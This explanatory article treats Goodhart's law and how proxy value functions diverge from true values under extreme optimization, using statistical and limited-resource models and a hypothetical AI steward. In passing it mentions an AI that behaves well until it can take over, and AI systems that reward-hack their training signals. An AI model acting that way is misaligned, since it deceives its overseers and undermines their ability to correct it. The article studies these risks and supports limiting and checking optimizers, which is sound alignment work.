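# Why values that agree in ordinary cases diverge at civilizational extremes

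## Value functions, proxies and Goodhart's law

A value function is a rule that scores possible states of the world from worse to better. Two value functions can rank almost every familiar state in the same order but put very different states at the top. This difference hardly shows while nobody can make more than small changes to the world, but it may become very harmful once a government or an AI system can rearrange a whole society to raise one particular score. The concern applies to values that are broadly good but slightly wrong, even if the AI system is not hostile or deceptive.

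### Pleasure and happy lives

One value function, used by hedonic utilitarians, adds up all the pleasure in the world and subtracts all the pain. Another adds up happy lives, giving more weight to happier ones. *Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don’t Control the Long-term Future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the two agree at present because only creatures with lives can feel pleasure. Anyone who wants more pleasure has to produce it in such creatures. For example, a vaccine or a good school raises both totals.

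Suppose that one of the two determines how all of society's resources are used, and that technology can produce experiences artificially. The essay describes simulating a man as he prepares to propose to his girlfriend and she says yes, then running the moment of her answer on a loop. The loop yields a great deal of pleasure without the computation needed to simulate the relationship that led up to it. The simulations might also leave out other people. If 1,000 simulated people all know one another, each needs mental models of the other 999, which makes 999,000 models in total. People simulated alone need none of these, so the same computers might run many more of them. The pleasure that takes the least computation might even be a single experience, such as that of an excitable butterfly sipping nectar, copied as often as the hardware allows. Resources arranged to yield the most pleasure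 are called hedonium, a term Carl Shulman introduced in 2012, according to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Hedonium*. A world full of hedonium might contain no lives at all, and the happy-lives function would then score it at zero.

The two functions might never diverge. Perhaps only a conscious being can feel pleasure, and perhaps consciousness requires plans, beliefs and a sense of time. Maximizing pleasure would then mean making something like lives. The essay accepts this possibility but argues against resting one's values on an empirical claim that could turn out false. A committed hedonist could instead accept the looped proposal as the better world and conclude that the happy-lives function is mistaken.

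### Terms

The true values, written V, are the value function we would want a powerful agent to act on. A proxy, U, is the value function the agent does act on, which resembles V but is not identical to it. The error is the gap between the two:

X = U − V

When X is positive, the proxy overrates a state. If X is the same in every state, it does no harm, because U and V rank the states identically. X becomes a problem when it varies enough between states that the proxy ranks a worse state above a better one. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey of how AI systems exploit flaws in their training signals, calls a proxy misspecified whenever it fails to preserve the true order of preference.

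Some writers doubt that V exists in the form this notation assumes. *I still endorse my Reducing Goodhart sequence*, a LessWrong post, argues that people do not have a hidden set of true values. Anyone who tries to infer a person's values must first make choices, such as how to treat statements that change over time, and different choices would produce a different V. A reader who shares this doubt can still use the notation to compare any two candidate value functions, as with pleasure and happy lives.

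An optimizer is anything that searches possible states or plans for those that score high on a value function, such as a shopper comparing ten toasters or a program trying millions of chip layouts. Selection strength is how hard the optimizer searches. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) express it as a threshold c. The optimizer accepts only states whose proxy score is at least c, so raising c strengthens the selection. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) instead uses the fraction α of options that the optimizer keeps, ranked by proxy score. Selection is stronger when α is smaller, so keeping the best one in a billion is much stronger selection than keeping the best tenth.

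Familiar states resemble the conditions in which people formed their values, or in which developers trained and tested an AI system. Extreme states, such as a completely redesigned society or a population spread across many star systems, lie far outside that range.

### Goodhart's law

The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical pattern tends to break down when policymakers use it to control the economy. Later writers gave Goodhart's law its popular wording, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. For instance, a hospital that aims for shorter stays can reach its target by sending patients home too early.

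Goodhart's law covers several mechanisms. In *Goodhart Taxonomy* (2017), the AI alignment researcher Scott Garrabrant distinguished four, using the link between height and basketball skill as his running example. AI researchers still cite his list, as *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) does.

Regressional Goodhart is the shortfall that occurs because selecting options with high proxy scores also selects options whose scores overstate their true value. In Garrabrant's example, taller people tend to be better at basketball, but the best player is only 6 ft 3 in (1.91 m), and a random seven-footer in their twenties would probably not be as good.

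Causal Goodhart occurs when someone tries to achieve a goal by changing a proxy that does not cause it. For example, a person who wants to be taller might notice that good basketball players are tall and start practising basketball.

Adversarial Goodhart occurs when another agent with its own goals learns what the proxy is and games it. For example, aspiring professional basketball players might lie about their height. An AI system that behaves well only until it has the power to take over is another example, so it falls outside a discussion of small, unintentional errors.

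Extremal Goodhart occurs because states with extreme proxy scores differ in kind from those in which people saw the proxy and the goal agree. Garrabrant's example is Robert Wadlow, the tallest man on record. Guinness World Records' *Tallest man ever* gives his height as 2.72 m (8 ft 11.1 in) when he was last measured, on 27 June 1940. A basketball scout who assumed that taller players are always better would have signed him. But Wadlow's height came from a pituitary disorder that made his body produce too much growth hormone. He needed leg braces to walk and had little feeling in his legs and feet. According to Guinness World Records' *Robert Wadlow*, he did not notice a brace rubbing against his skin. The wound became infected, and he died at 22, less than three weeks after that last measurement.

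The scout could not have foreseen the problem from statistics on ordinary players. So few people are close to Wadlow's height that they could all be hopeless at basketball without weakening the overall correlation between height and skill.

Searching harder has different effects in the regressional and extremal types. Garrabrant notes that if the only problem is regressional, the option with the highest proxy score is still the one to pick. It will be worse than its score suggests, but on average better than options with lower scores. Whether this holds depends on how often very large errors occur. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* argues that the regressional type isn't Goodhart's law at all. Height was an imperfect guide to skill before anyone selected on it, and it is no worse a guide among the very tall.

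Under extremal Goodhart, searching harder for a high proxy score can undo the gains in true value that earlier search produced. Garrabrant gives an example in which a proxy U and the true value V are positively correlated, each follows a bell curve with an average of zero, and no possible state lies outside a circle of radius r, so U² + V² ≤ r². Suppose we draw states at random and keep the one with the highest U. At first, more draws raise both U and V in the state we keep. As the number of draws grows without limit, however, the boundary determines the outcome instead of the correlation. The state we keep approaches the point where U = r and V = 0, so its true value is no higher than that of an average draw.

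Manheim and Garrabrant divide the extremal type into two forms. In one, model insufficiency, a single relationship holds everywhere, but the proxy is a simplified version of it that fits only the region people have observed. Suppose, for example, that s measures how far a policy goes and that V = s − s²/100. Observers who have seen only values of s between 0 and 5 could reasonably adopt the simpler rule U = s, since the error, s²/100, never exceeds 0.25 in that range. If an optimizer keeps raising s, U rises without limit, but V peaks at 25 when s is 50, returns to 0 when s is 100, and falls to −200 when s is 200.

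The other form is a change in regime, where a different process operates beyond some point. V = U + x when U is at most some level a, and V = U + y when U is higher. In Manheim and Garrabrant's weather examples, instruments may read too low once the wind exceeds what they were designed for, and the relationship between wind speed and height changes above the lowest layer of the atmosphere. Someone could learn the low-altitude relationship perfectly and still be wrong higher up. Wadlow fits this form because his height had a different cause from that of ordinary tall people.

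The two forms need different precautions. Closer study of familiar states may reveal a small curve that a simple model left out, but it cannot reveal y if every recorded case lies below a.

### What is special about an AI steward

An AI steward is an AI system to which people have given lasting control over how a civilization uses its resources. No system holds such a position, but AI leaders have disputed whether people should willingly step aside for superintelligent systems, as Madison Mills of Axios reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (November 2026). Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of human control, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026). Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, then called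 it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to step aside and said AI should stay subject to democratic processes, as Amanda Castro reports in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026).

Most policymakers optimize by changing a few things and leaving the rest alone. A finance minister choosing between tax rates of 20 and 22 per cent is comparing two societies that both closely resemble the present one. If the choice proves bad, voters and markets react before the minister makes the next one.

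A steward chooses among whole arrangements of society, including what work exists, how children grow up and what kinds of minds there are. A hundred yes-or-no choices about institutions combine into about 10³⁰ possible societies, but the world has only about 200 countries to learn from. Nearly all the options are therefore societies that nobody has seen, so nobody has checked whether U and V still agree in them. Whether a steward would choose such a society is a separate question.

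The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism* (2024), observes that people have seldom had to worry about an agent that could arrange all the matter and energy within reach to suit one consistent set of values. He compares classical utilitarians, who want the most happiness net of suffering, with negative utilitarians, who want the least suffering. The two groups have much in common, including their thinking styles and the blogs they write for. But with that much power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians would prefer it empty.

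### The main views and what divides them

On the most pessimistic view, extreme optimization for slightly wrong values leads to a world of little or no worth. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known defender, holds that human value has many dimensions and that losing one of them can ruin the whole. Carlsmith restates the argument in terms of extremal Goodhart. U and V may agree within a small search space but lose all correlation in a much larger one, so that the state with the highest U is, by V, no better than a randomly chosen one. He adds that this is not an airtight proof. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) formally derives a similar result, that a sufficiently capable agent maximizing a proxy brings about catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of detail, although an agent with tightly limited capabilities can still improve on the present.

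A related view in moral philosophy is that most achievable value lies in a few exact outcomes. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse call a future near-best if it has at least 90 per cent of the value of the best feasible one. If only a narrow range of futures is near-best, even a well-meaning civilization could fail to reach one.

Others reply that nearly right values are good enough, because an agent that cares about most of what matters will produce most of it. Carlsmith reports a related objection from the researcher Katja Grace that Yudkowsky's examples of slightly wrong values, such as human values without boredom, differ from the right values in quite specific ways.

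Another reply is that the danger exists in principle, but realistic optimizers stay near familiar states. In *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* (2018), Manheim gives designers some reason to hope for this. He treats regressional and extremal effects as mistakes of over-optimization, and recommends limiting the optimizer's power and checking its results externally before it moves into unfamiliar states.

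One question dividing these views is whether error grows faster than value as selection strengthens, so that past some point a higher proxy score U comes mostly from the error X. *Weak vs Quantitative Extinction-level Goodhart's Law* distinguishes two claims about this danger. The weaker claim is that every misspecified goal becomes dangerous at some level of optimization, which may differ from goal to goal. The stronger claim is that a single level is dangerous for all of them. If only the weaker claim is true, a goal with a small enough error might do no serious harm at any level a real optimizer could reach.

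Another question is whether learned values hold up under distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which a person or an AI system learned something and those in which they use it. The last question is whether an AI steward would produce unprecedented states at all, or would leave most of civilization recognizable to people living today.

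## The statistical case for divergence

The simplest reason to expect a proxy U and the true values V to diverge at the extremes is statistical, and it applies to any two measures that are correlated but not identical. On its own, it shows only that the state with the highest U is unlikely to be the one with the highest V. Some writers also argue that a long enough search for high U undoes the gains in V, or even leaves a world worth almost nothing, but those conclusions need extra assumptions.

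### Why the tails come apart

People who are extreme on one measure are rarely equally extreme on another measure that correlates with it. *Why the tails come apart* (Lewis, 2014) gives examples from sport. The average player in the National Basketball Association is about 6 ft 7 in (2.01 m) tall, but many thousands of American men taller than that do not play in it. The tennis players with the fastest serves on record were very good but not the best of their time.

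One possible explanation is that a helpful trait becomes harmful in excess. Very tall players, for example, might be less agile. Lewis guesses that such hidden trade-offs are common. But the highest scorers on one measure differ from the highest scorers on the other in so many pairs of measures that he looks for a cause that would operate even where more is always better.

A scatter plot of people's scores on two measures shows each person as a point, with one measure on the horizontal axis and the other on the vertical axis. If the measures are correlated, the points form a tilted ellipse, which is narrower when the correlation is stronger. An ellipse has rounded ends, so the point furthest to the right is not the highest point. In a large sample, some people will usually fall in the bulges on either side of the tip, so the person who comes first on one measure will not come first on the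 other.

Lewis also explains this with a toy model in which a person's wealth is the sum of their intelligence and conscientiousness. The two traits matter equally, are independent of each other, and each follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). Scores on such traits are usually measured in standard deviations (SD). About two thirds of people are within 1 SD of the average, and only about one in 30,000 is more than 4 SD above it.

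In Lewis's round figures, a population with ten people at +4 SD of intelligence has about 500 at +3 SD. Both groups have average conscientiousness, so the more intelligent group is richer by 1 SD on average. But the larger group is more likely to include someone who is also exceptionally conscientious. The essay *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives tables and formulas for the largest value to expect in a normal sample. By these, the most conscientious of ten people is typically about 1.5 SD above average, and the most conscientious of 500 is about 3 SD above. The richest person in the +4 group then has a total of about 5.5 (4 + 1.5), and the richest in the +3 group has about 6 (3 + 3).

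The richest person is therefore probably not one of the most intelligent, although in this model extra intelligence never makes anyone poorer. Someone who knows only how intelligent two people are should still bet that the more intelligent one is richer. Lewis applies the same reasoning to choosing charities. The charity with the highest estimated effect is probably not the best one, but the donor does not know which of the others is better, so the estimate is still the best guide.

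### What a high proxy score predicts

The same reasoning can be made exact for U and V. Suppose that across possible states both follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and an SD of 1, and that their joint distribution is normal too. Let r be the correlation between them. If a state has a proxy score of u, its expected true value is

E[V | U = u] = r × u

and the true values of states with that score vary around this figure with an SD of √(1 − r²).

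With a correlation of 0.9, a state with a proxy score of +6 has an expected true value of +5.4. The other 0.6 is the expected error X. Choosing such a state is strong selection, since only about one in a billion scores that high, but the expected error is still a tenth of the score, as it is at +2. The table shows results for other scores when r is 0.9.

| Proxy score U | Expected true value V | Expected error X | Chance that V is at least as high as U |
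|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 32% |
| 6 | 5.4 | 0.6 | 8% |
| 10 | 9.0 | 1.0 | 1% |
| 20 | 18.0 | 2.0 | about 2 in a million |

The chance in the last column falls because the expected error grows with the score while the variation around the expected value stays at 0.44. Expected true value still rises with every row. If an optimizer's required score goes from +6 to +10, it is less likely to find a state as good as its score indicates, but the state it finds will on average be much better.

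The statistician Masaaki Sibuya proved a general result of this kind in 1960. Some share of the states in the top fraction p by U are also in the top fraction p by V. If U and V are jointly normal with any correlation below 1, that share falls to zero as p gets smaller. Statisticians call the limit of the share the tail dependence coefficient, and they call U and V asymptotically independent when it is zero (Kiriliouk, Segers and Warchoł, 2014, *Nonparametric estimation of extremal dependence*).

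The word "independent" is misleading here because the share can fall very slowly. With a correlation of 0.9, about 54 per cent of the top 1 per cent of states by U are also in the top 1 per cent by V. Among the top one in a million, the share is still about 26 per cent, compared with one in a million for unrelated measures. Kiriliouk and colleagues describe a second coefficient that distinguishes these cases. The chance that a state is in the top fraction p of both measures is p² if the measures are unrelated and p if they are identical. For normal measures with correlation r, it shrinks roughly as p to the power 2/(1 + r). When r is 0.9, this is p^1.05, so the pair behaves much more like identical measures than unrelated ones. The second coefficient converts this power to a number between −1 and 1, which is r for normal measures.

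Coming first on both measures is harder than being near the top of both. In simulations reported in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, for the same item to have an even chance of topping both lists, the correlation must be about 0.78 with 10 items and about 0.91 with 100. In a long enough list, the top items will probably differ even if the correlation is 0.9999. The essay therefore warns against concluding that a trait does not matter because the person with the most of it is not the best performer. It also argues that coming first on every measure is usually a poor standard, since people generally care about how good the chosen item is.

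A commenter on Lewis's essay points out another way evidence from top performers can mislead. If a school admits pupils with roughly the same total score, those who are better at mathematics will tend to do worse on verbal tests, even though the two abilities go together in the general population. A proxy may likewise look useless among a few outstanding cases only because of how those cases were selected.

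Lewis's essay contains a slip that makes the tails seem to separate faster than they do. He treats each measure as a vector, a list of everyone's scores, and says that the cosine of the angle between the two vectors is R², the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for. If the scores are measured from their averages, the cosine is the correlation r. In his example, the angle is 60 degrees and a score of +4 SD on a factor predicts +2 SD on the outcome. That is right for a correlation of 0.5, but the factor then accounts for a quarter of the variation, not half as he says. A factor that accounted for half would have a correlation of about 0.71, and +4 SD would predict about +2.8 SD.

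All these figures assume normal distributions, and some correlated measures behave differently. Kiriliouk and colleagues analysed weekly share prices from 2000 to 2013. For JP Morgan and Citibank, their tests could not rule out that losses stay linked however large they become. For JP Morgan and IBM, they ruled this out at every threshold they tried. *Asymptotic independence for unimodal densities* (2009) finds that asymptotic independence survives quite severe changes to the shape of a distribution, so exact normality is not essential. But the result for the two banks suggests that a strong common cause may override it. If U and V had such a cause, they might agree better at the extremes than the normal model predicts. They might also agree much worse, particularly if the error is heavy-tailed, so that very large errors are more common than the model assumes.

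Suppose, however, that the normal model is right and an AI steward chooses worlds by a proxy, U, that has a correlation of 0.9 with true value, V. The steward will almost certainly miss the best world. But in any large random sample of worlds, the highest U and the highest V are on average equally far above zero, so choosing by U gains about 90 per cent as much value as choosing by V. This percentage is the same for a thousand worlds as for a billion. The absolute loss grows as the search widens, but the steward never does worse by searching more widely, and a slightly wrong value function is not disastrous in this model.

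### A boundary on what is possible

In the normal model, U and V have no upper limit, and for any score, some possible state reaches it on both. But real societies have limited matter, energy and time, which may prevent U and V from being very high at the same time.

Garrabrant's *Goodhart Taxonomy* gives an example in which the normal model is limited to a circle. An unlimited search for high U then ends at the point on the circle's edge where V is zero.

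The table shows how the gains disappear, using a correlation of 0.9 and a radius of 5. It gives the approximate result of keeping the state with the highest U.

| Number of random draws | U of the chosen state | Expected V of the chosen state |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.3 |
| 10,000 | 3.5 | 3.0 |
| 1 million | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 250 billion | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| 2 × 10²² | 4.9 | 0.9 |
| no limit | 5.0 | 0 |

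Up to about 10,000 draws, searching harder improves both scores. The correlation predicts a true value of V = 0.9U, a straight line on the graph that crosses the circle where U is about 3.7. Beyond that crossing, no state has the true value that the correlation predicts. For example, the line predicts a true value of 4.05 when U is 4.5, but the highest true value within the circle is about 2.2. When U is 5, only one state is left, and its true value is zero.

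A random search needs an enormous number of draws to do much damage in this example, but a capable optimizer does not have to draw at random. If it knew the equation of the circle, it could calculate the rightmost point in one step. The number of draws in the table is therefore a poor guide to how much intelligence or computing power an optimizer would need to reach the bad states.

The result also depends on the shape of the boundary. If U and V can each be as high as 5 whatever the other is, the boundary is a square, and an exhaustive search for the highest U would end at U = 5 with V around 4.4. If the boundary were a tilted ellipse like the one in Lewis's scatter plot, reaching as far as U = 5, the search would end with V = 4.5. Garrabrant says only that the boundary need not follow the correlation. His example proves that the gains from a good proxy can vanish, but whether they will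 depends on what limits the possible states and whether raising U at that limit lowers V.

His everyday example is the human taste for sugar. Sugar was scarce where people evolved, and foods containing it tended to help them survive. Now that people can get as much as they like, many eat far too much and become less healthy. Our ancestors could not get enough sugar for their taste for it to conflict with being well nourished.

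Even the worst result in the circle example, a true value of zero, need not be a catastrophe, because zero is the average for the states that the optimizer draws from. If those states resemble present-day societies, the optimizer ends up with a society about as good as an ordinary one and misses the chance to find a better one.

### The claim that value is fragile

In January 2009 Yudkowsky published an essay arguing that value is fragile. He wrote that a future not shaped by detailed inheritance from human morals "will contain almost nothing of worth". He has used his phone number to illustrate how losing one dimension of value could ruin the rest, since dialling nine of the ten digits correctly does not reach someone who is 90 per cent similar to him.

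His main example is boredom, the human desire not to keep doing the same thing. He imagines a mind that has nearly all human values but lacks this one. It searches for the best experience until further searching no longer seems worthwhile, then replays the best one it found for as long as the universe lasts. In this scenario, the lack of boredom eliminates learning, friendship, surprise and everything else that takes more than one experience, even though other people might regard boredom as a minor irritation.

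Yudkowsky gives two similar examples. In one, a mind enjoys the feelings of making discoveries and falling in love but does not care whether it has really discovered anything or met anyone. In the other, a mind makes real discoveries but has no conscious experience, so nobody enjoys them. He accepts that some losses would do less damage. In a related essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, he names sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the three most important human qualities. He thinks losing any one of them would eliminate most of the future's expected value, but that people might want to be friends with an alien species that had evolved only those three.

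The boredom example shows the divergence without any statistics. Suppose a civilization has the resources to run N experiences. V counts each different experience once and gives nothing for repeats, while U counts every repeat in full. As long as nobody can repeat an experience exactly, the two functions agree. Once exact copies are possible, an optimizer acting on U runs N copies of the best experience, and V counts only the first. If N different experiences of nearly the same quality are available, the optimizer achieves only about 1/N of the value possible under V, or one billionth if N is a billion.

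Such a loss is much worse than anything in the normal model, and it happens because U gives variety no weight. A description of V would need few changes to become a description of the proxy U, but U's error in scoring worlds full of copies is enormous.

People also disagree about how bad the outcome would be. Carlsmith notes that some of his friends endorse repeating the best experience forever, or living in a machine that supplies ideal experiences. He is not keen on such machines himself, but he thinks it would be worth giving up a lot to get a universe full of bliss instead of one full of paperclips, the standard example of a worthless outcome. On that view, an AI steward without boredom would waste much of the future's potential value but not all of it.

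A few examples cannot show that small errors generally have such effects. Carlsmith observes that Yudkowsky sometimes seems to make this general claim. Yudkowsky has described gradually mutating an exact, 1,000-byte specification of worthwhile happiness, and he expects the value an AI would create from the altered version to fall off rapidly. If he is right, almost any mistake in specifying values is serious, including mistakes nobody has thought to look for.

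### The premise that the strong claim needs

Carlsmith's restatement in terms of extremal Goodhart is an attempt to support this general claim. In full, it has five steps.

1. U and V are similar enough to be correlated within a limited range of states.
2. An extreme optimizer searches a much larger space of states.
3. In that larger space, knowing that a state has the highest possible U tells us nothing about its V.
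4. We should therefore expect that state to have the average true value of all the states in the space.
5. The average state is an arbitrary arrangement of matter and energy, which is worth about nothing.

Nearly everything depends on step 3. In symbols, it assumes that

E[V | U is as high as possible] = E[V]

This claim is false in the normal model whenever the correlation is above zero, because a higher U always predicts a higher V. It is true in Garrabrant's circle, but only because the circle reaches its highest U at the average value of V. It would be false with a square boundary. The circle does not support step 5 either, because its average is taken over naturally occurring states, not arbitrary arrangements of matter.

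A weak correlation across the larger space would not establish step 3, because a correlation describes all the states together and step 3 is about the highest-scoring ones. Suppose nearly every arrangement of matter is rubble, which U and V both score close to zero, with small, unrelated variations. A tiny fraction of arrangements are flourishing civilizations, which both functions score very highly. If civilizations are rare enough, the overall correlation between U and V is close to zero, but the state with the highest U is still a flourishing civilization. Two measures can also correlate strongly overall and still diverge at the top, as Robert Wadlow's case shows.

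Step 3 is especially hard to accept when U and V have a large part in common. Suppose U = A + B and V = A + C, where the shared term A might be the number of happy people. Other things being equal, a state with an extremely high U will have a lot of both A and B, so a high U is evidence of a high V. It stops being evidence only if something cancels the connection. For example, producing the most B might leave no room for A, or producing a lot of A might destroy an equally valuable amount of C.

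Carlsmith says the argument's supporters need to explain much more fully when and why the correlation between U and V would break down, and he does not claim to have done so himself. He also points out that the argument, as stated, sets no minimum difference between two sets of values, so it would apply between two humans as well as between humans and AI.

The most obvious way for B to crowd out A and C is by competing with them for limited resources. If all three need the same land, energy or computing power, whatever the optimizer uses for B is unavailable for the others.

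## The case from limited resources

When resources are limited, an optimizer can raise its score by taking them away from whatever the proxy leaves out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this process and shows when it lowers true value. Unlike the statistical case, this model needs no assumption about how the error X is distributed across states.

Most proxies leave something out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, compare an AI system's objective to a contract. Contracts rarely cover every situation because the people drafting them do not think of everything, may not want to spend time on unlikely cases, and cannot include terms that nobody can measure or describe. Designers of AI objectives face the same difficulties. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that rewarding only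 what is measurable can do harm. For example, a school that pays teachers by test results may get more test preparation and less creative problem-solving.

### The model and its first theorem

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, a state of the world is a list of L numbers. Each number is the amount of one good people care about, such as friendship or clean air, and each good has a lowest possible amount. Increasing any good raises the true value V if the others stay the same. The proxy U includes only J of the L goods, and increasing any of those raises U.

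A state of the world is possible only if its cost, given by a cost function, stays within a fixed limit. Increasing any good raises the cost, so once the world reaches the limit, more of one good means less of another. The optimizer changes the world gradually, passing only through possible states, and increases U as far as it can.

The first theorem is that if the optimizer settles on a final state, every omitted good is at its floor there. To prove this, suppose an omitted good were still above its floor. The optimizer could lower it slightly, which would free some resources without changing U. Using those resources for a good that the proxy includes would then raise U. The state therefore did not have the highest possible U, and the optimizer would not have settled there.

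The proof does not depend on how much people value the omitted good or how little the optimizer gains by removing it. But the theorem describes only the final state, not how long it takes to reach it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell add that this state might not be bad.

### An example with four goods

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. V is the sum of the four amounts. User attention and screen space are limited, so the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

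Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each, and diversity and well-being at 6 each. V is then 16, and the squares add up to 80, which leaves 20 units of resources unused. The table shows what happens if the optimizer uses those 20 units first and then takes equally from diversity and well-being.

| State | Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy U | True value V |
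|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| No spare resources left | 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| Highest V | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| V back to its starting level | 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| Highest U | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Following the incomplete proxy works well for much of the way. The optimizer even passes through the best possible state, but it has no reason to stop there. The last step has the worst trade-off, raising U by only 0.14 while lowering V by 1.86. An optimizer that stopped at 99 per cent of the highest possible U would leave V at about 16, where it began.

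The final loss is modest, since the system ends with 71 per cent of the highest possible true value, although it has eliminated two of the four things its designers wanted. Under the same rule, with 100 goods and a proxy that omitted only one, it would end with 99.5 per cent. If the four-good world had started with 3 of each good, V would have risen from 12 to 14.1.

These results depend on adding the goods together. If V were the product of the four amounts, the final state would be worth nothing, because two of those amounts are zero. Multiplying would be closer to Yudkowsky's claim that losing one dimension of value can ruin the rest.

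### When an omitted good can fall very low

Even if V is a plain sum, the outcome can be disastrous when an omitted good can fall far below zero. Well-being can fall that far because people can be miserable, not just lacking in happiness, whereas diversity can't drop below zero, the point at which there is no variety at all.

The sum of squares cannot describe this case, because an amount of −10 would use as many resources as an amount of 10. Suppose instead that each unit of well-being below zero frees one more unit of resources, perhaps because relieving misery takes a lot of them. If the floor for well-being is −100, the optimizer has 200 units to use on revenue and engagement, which reach 10 each. U rises to 20, and V falls to −80.

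Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem generalizes this. For any incomplete proxy and any level of true value V, however low, maximizing the proxy eventually takes V to that level or below if the floor of an omitted good is low enough.

The theorem requires compactness, which roughly means that, ignoring the floors, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either unaffordable or worth less than the chosen level. Compactness guarantees that among all the affordable states worth at least that much, one has the highest U. But if an omitted good can fall below its level in that state, the optimizer can lower it and use the freed resources to raise U further. The states with the highest U overall must therefore all be worth less than the chosen level.

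Compactness holds if, for example, extra units of each good bring less and less value for the resources they use, subject to some technical conditions. It fails if trading one good for another stays worthwhile no matter how much has already been traded. The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives an example with two goods, x and y, where x + y can be at most 5 and true value is x + 2y. A proxy that includes only y leads the optimizer to give up x, but true value keeps rising because each unit of x given up makes room for a unit of y, which is worth twice as much.

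Neth argues that compactness is the wrong condition for explaining why proxies fail. Compactness alone does not ensure a loss, because a high floor may stop the optimizer before it does much harm. It also excludes any value function with a lowest possible value, although a proxy could plainly do damage even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

He suggests another condition, Actual Balance, which holds when at least one omitted good is now above its floor and every possible world with that good at its floor is worse than the present one. Under this condition, maximizing the proxy always leaves people worse off than doing nothing would. Such a loss can also occur when the condition fails. The recommender's starting state fails it, because a system with no well-being could reach a V of 17.3 with equal amounts of the other three goods, yet maximizing the proxy still causes a loss by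 eliminating both omitted goods. Many people would accept Actual Balance for conscious experience, because they think no amount of anything else could make up for its complete absence.

### Gains that help everything at once

A common objection is that the model rules out many of the best improvements people make. A peace agreement can make both sides safer and richer. Someone who stops sleeping on the floor and goes back to their bed may be better off in every way. In the model, the optimizer can improve everything at once only while there are unused resources, and increasing one good never makes more of another possible.

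Economists have long studied tasks that help each other. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) describes their distinction between complementarity, where effort on one task makes effort on another easier, and substitutability, where it makes the other harder. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model allows some complementarity, but it does not allow producing more of a good to save as many resources as it uses. If it did, the proof of the first theorem would fail, because lowering that good would no longer free resources.

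Suppose that output a and health h together use a² + h² − ah units of resources, out of 75 available. The last term represents the resources saved by having healthy workers. With no health, output can reach only 8.7. An optimizer that maximizes output alone will keep health at 5, which lets output reach 10. If true value is a + h, this state is worth 15, while the best possible state, with 8.7 of each, is worth 17.3. The optimizer keeps only as much health as is useful for output, but people want more because they also value health for its own sake.

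Wang and Huang (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, using a model of AI agents that divide a fixed amount of effort among several aspects of quality. The agents partly share the designer's values, so they may neglect the unmeasured aspects without abandoning them. Effort on a measured aspect can also improve an unmeasured one, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent. Wang and Huang argue that these side benefits reduce the neglect but do not end it unless every unmeasured aspect is perfectly tied to a measured one.

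The objection is strongest for a civilization that is still growing, because new technology can raise the resource limit. If it raised the limit in the recommender example from 100 to more than 128, even the state with the highest U would be worth more than the starting state. That highest-U state would still have no diversity or well-being, and its true value would be only 71 per cent of the maximum possible under the new limit.

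However, growth does not ensure that omitted goods keep up. The World Bank's *The Changing Wealth of Nations 2024* reports that in more than a quarter of countries, GDP per person rose while real wealth per person fell. Renewable natural capital per person, which includes forests, fell sharply worldwide. Population growth explains part of this, and no government maximizes GDP alone. One measure can therefore improve while something it omits gets worse, but these figures do not show how far an AI steward would take such a trade.

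The objection is much weaker for a civilization at its resource limits. It has already made every improvement that requires no tradeoff, so it can get more of one good only by giving up some of another. If it optimizes for an incomplete proxy, a good that the proxy omits would survive only as far as it helped produce something the proxy includes. Human health might survive this way while people do most of the work, but not once machines can do that work with fewer resources. A steward that kept control and kept expanding for long enough would probably come close to these limits.

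### Changing the proxy as the world changes

One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to prevent the optimizer from changing the omitted goods at all. In the recommender example, the optimizer would use up the spare resources and stop with V at 19.5. But under this remedy, a steward would have to hold constant many things that nobody had listed.

They also propose updating the proxy at regular intervals. Each time, people look at the state of the world and then give the optimizer a new proxy, keep the old one or switch the optimizer off. To choose well, people need to know each good's sensitivity, which is the value of a small increase in that good divided by the resources the increase would use.

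In the recommender example, the sensitivity of a good with amount s is 1/(2s). At the start it is 0.25 for revenue and engagement and about 0.08 for diversity and well-being, so the designers chose the right proxy for that moment. When all four amounts reach 5, each sensitivity is 0.1. If the optimizer went any further, diversity and well-being would become the better use of resources, so the designers should stop it or change the proxy at that point.

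Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that true value rises at every step if people always include the J most sensitive goods in the proxy and the optimizer meets certain conditions. The guarantee ends when the J + 1 most sensitive goods are equally sensitive. People can reach the best possible state by combining both remedies, which means holding the omitted goods constant and repeatedly choosing a proxy that includes only the most sensitive good and the least sensitive one.

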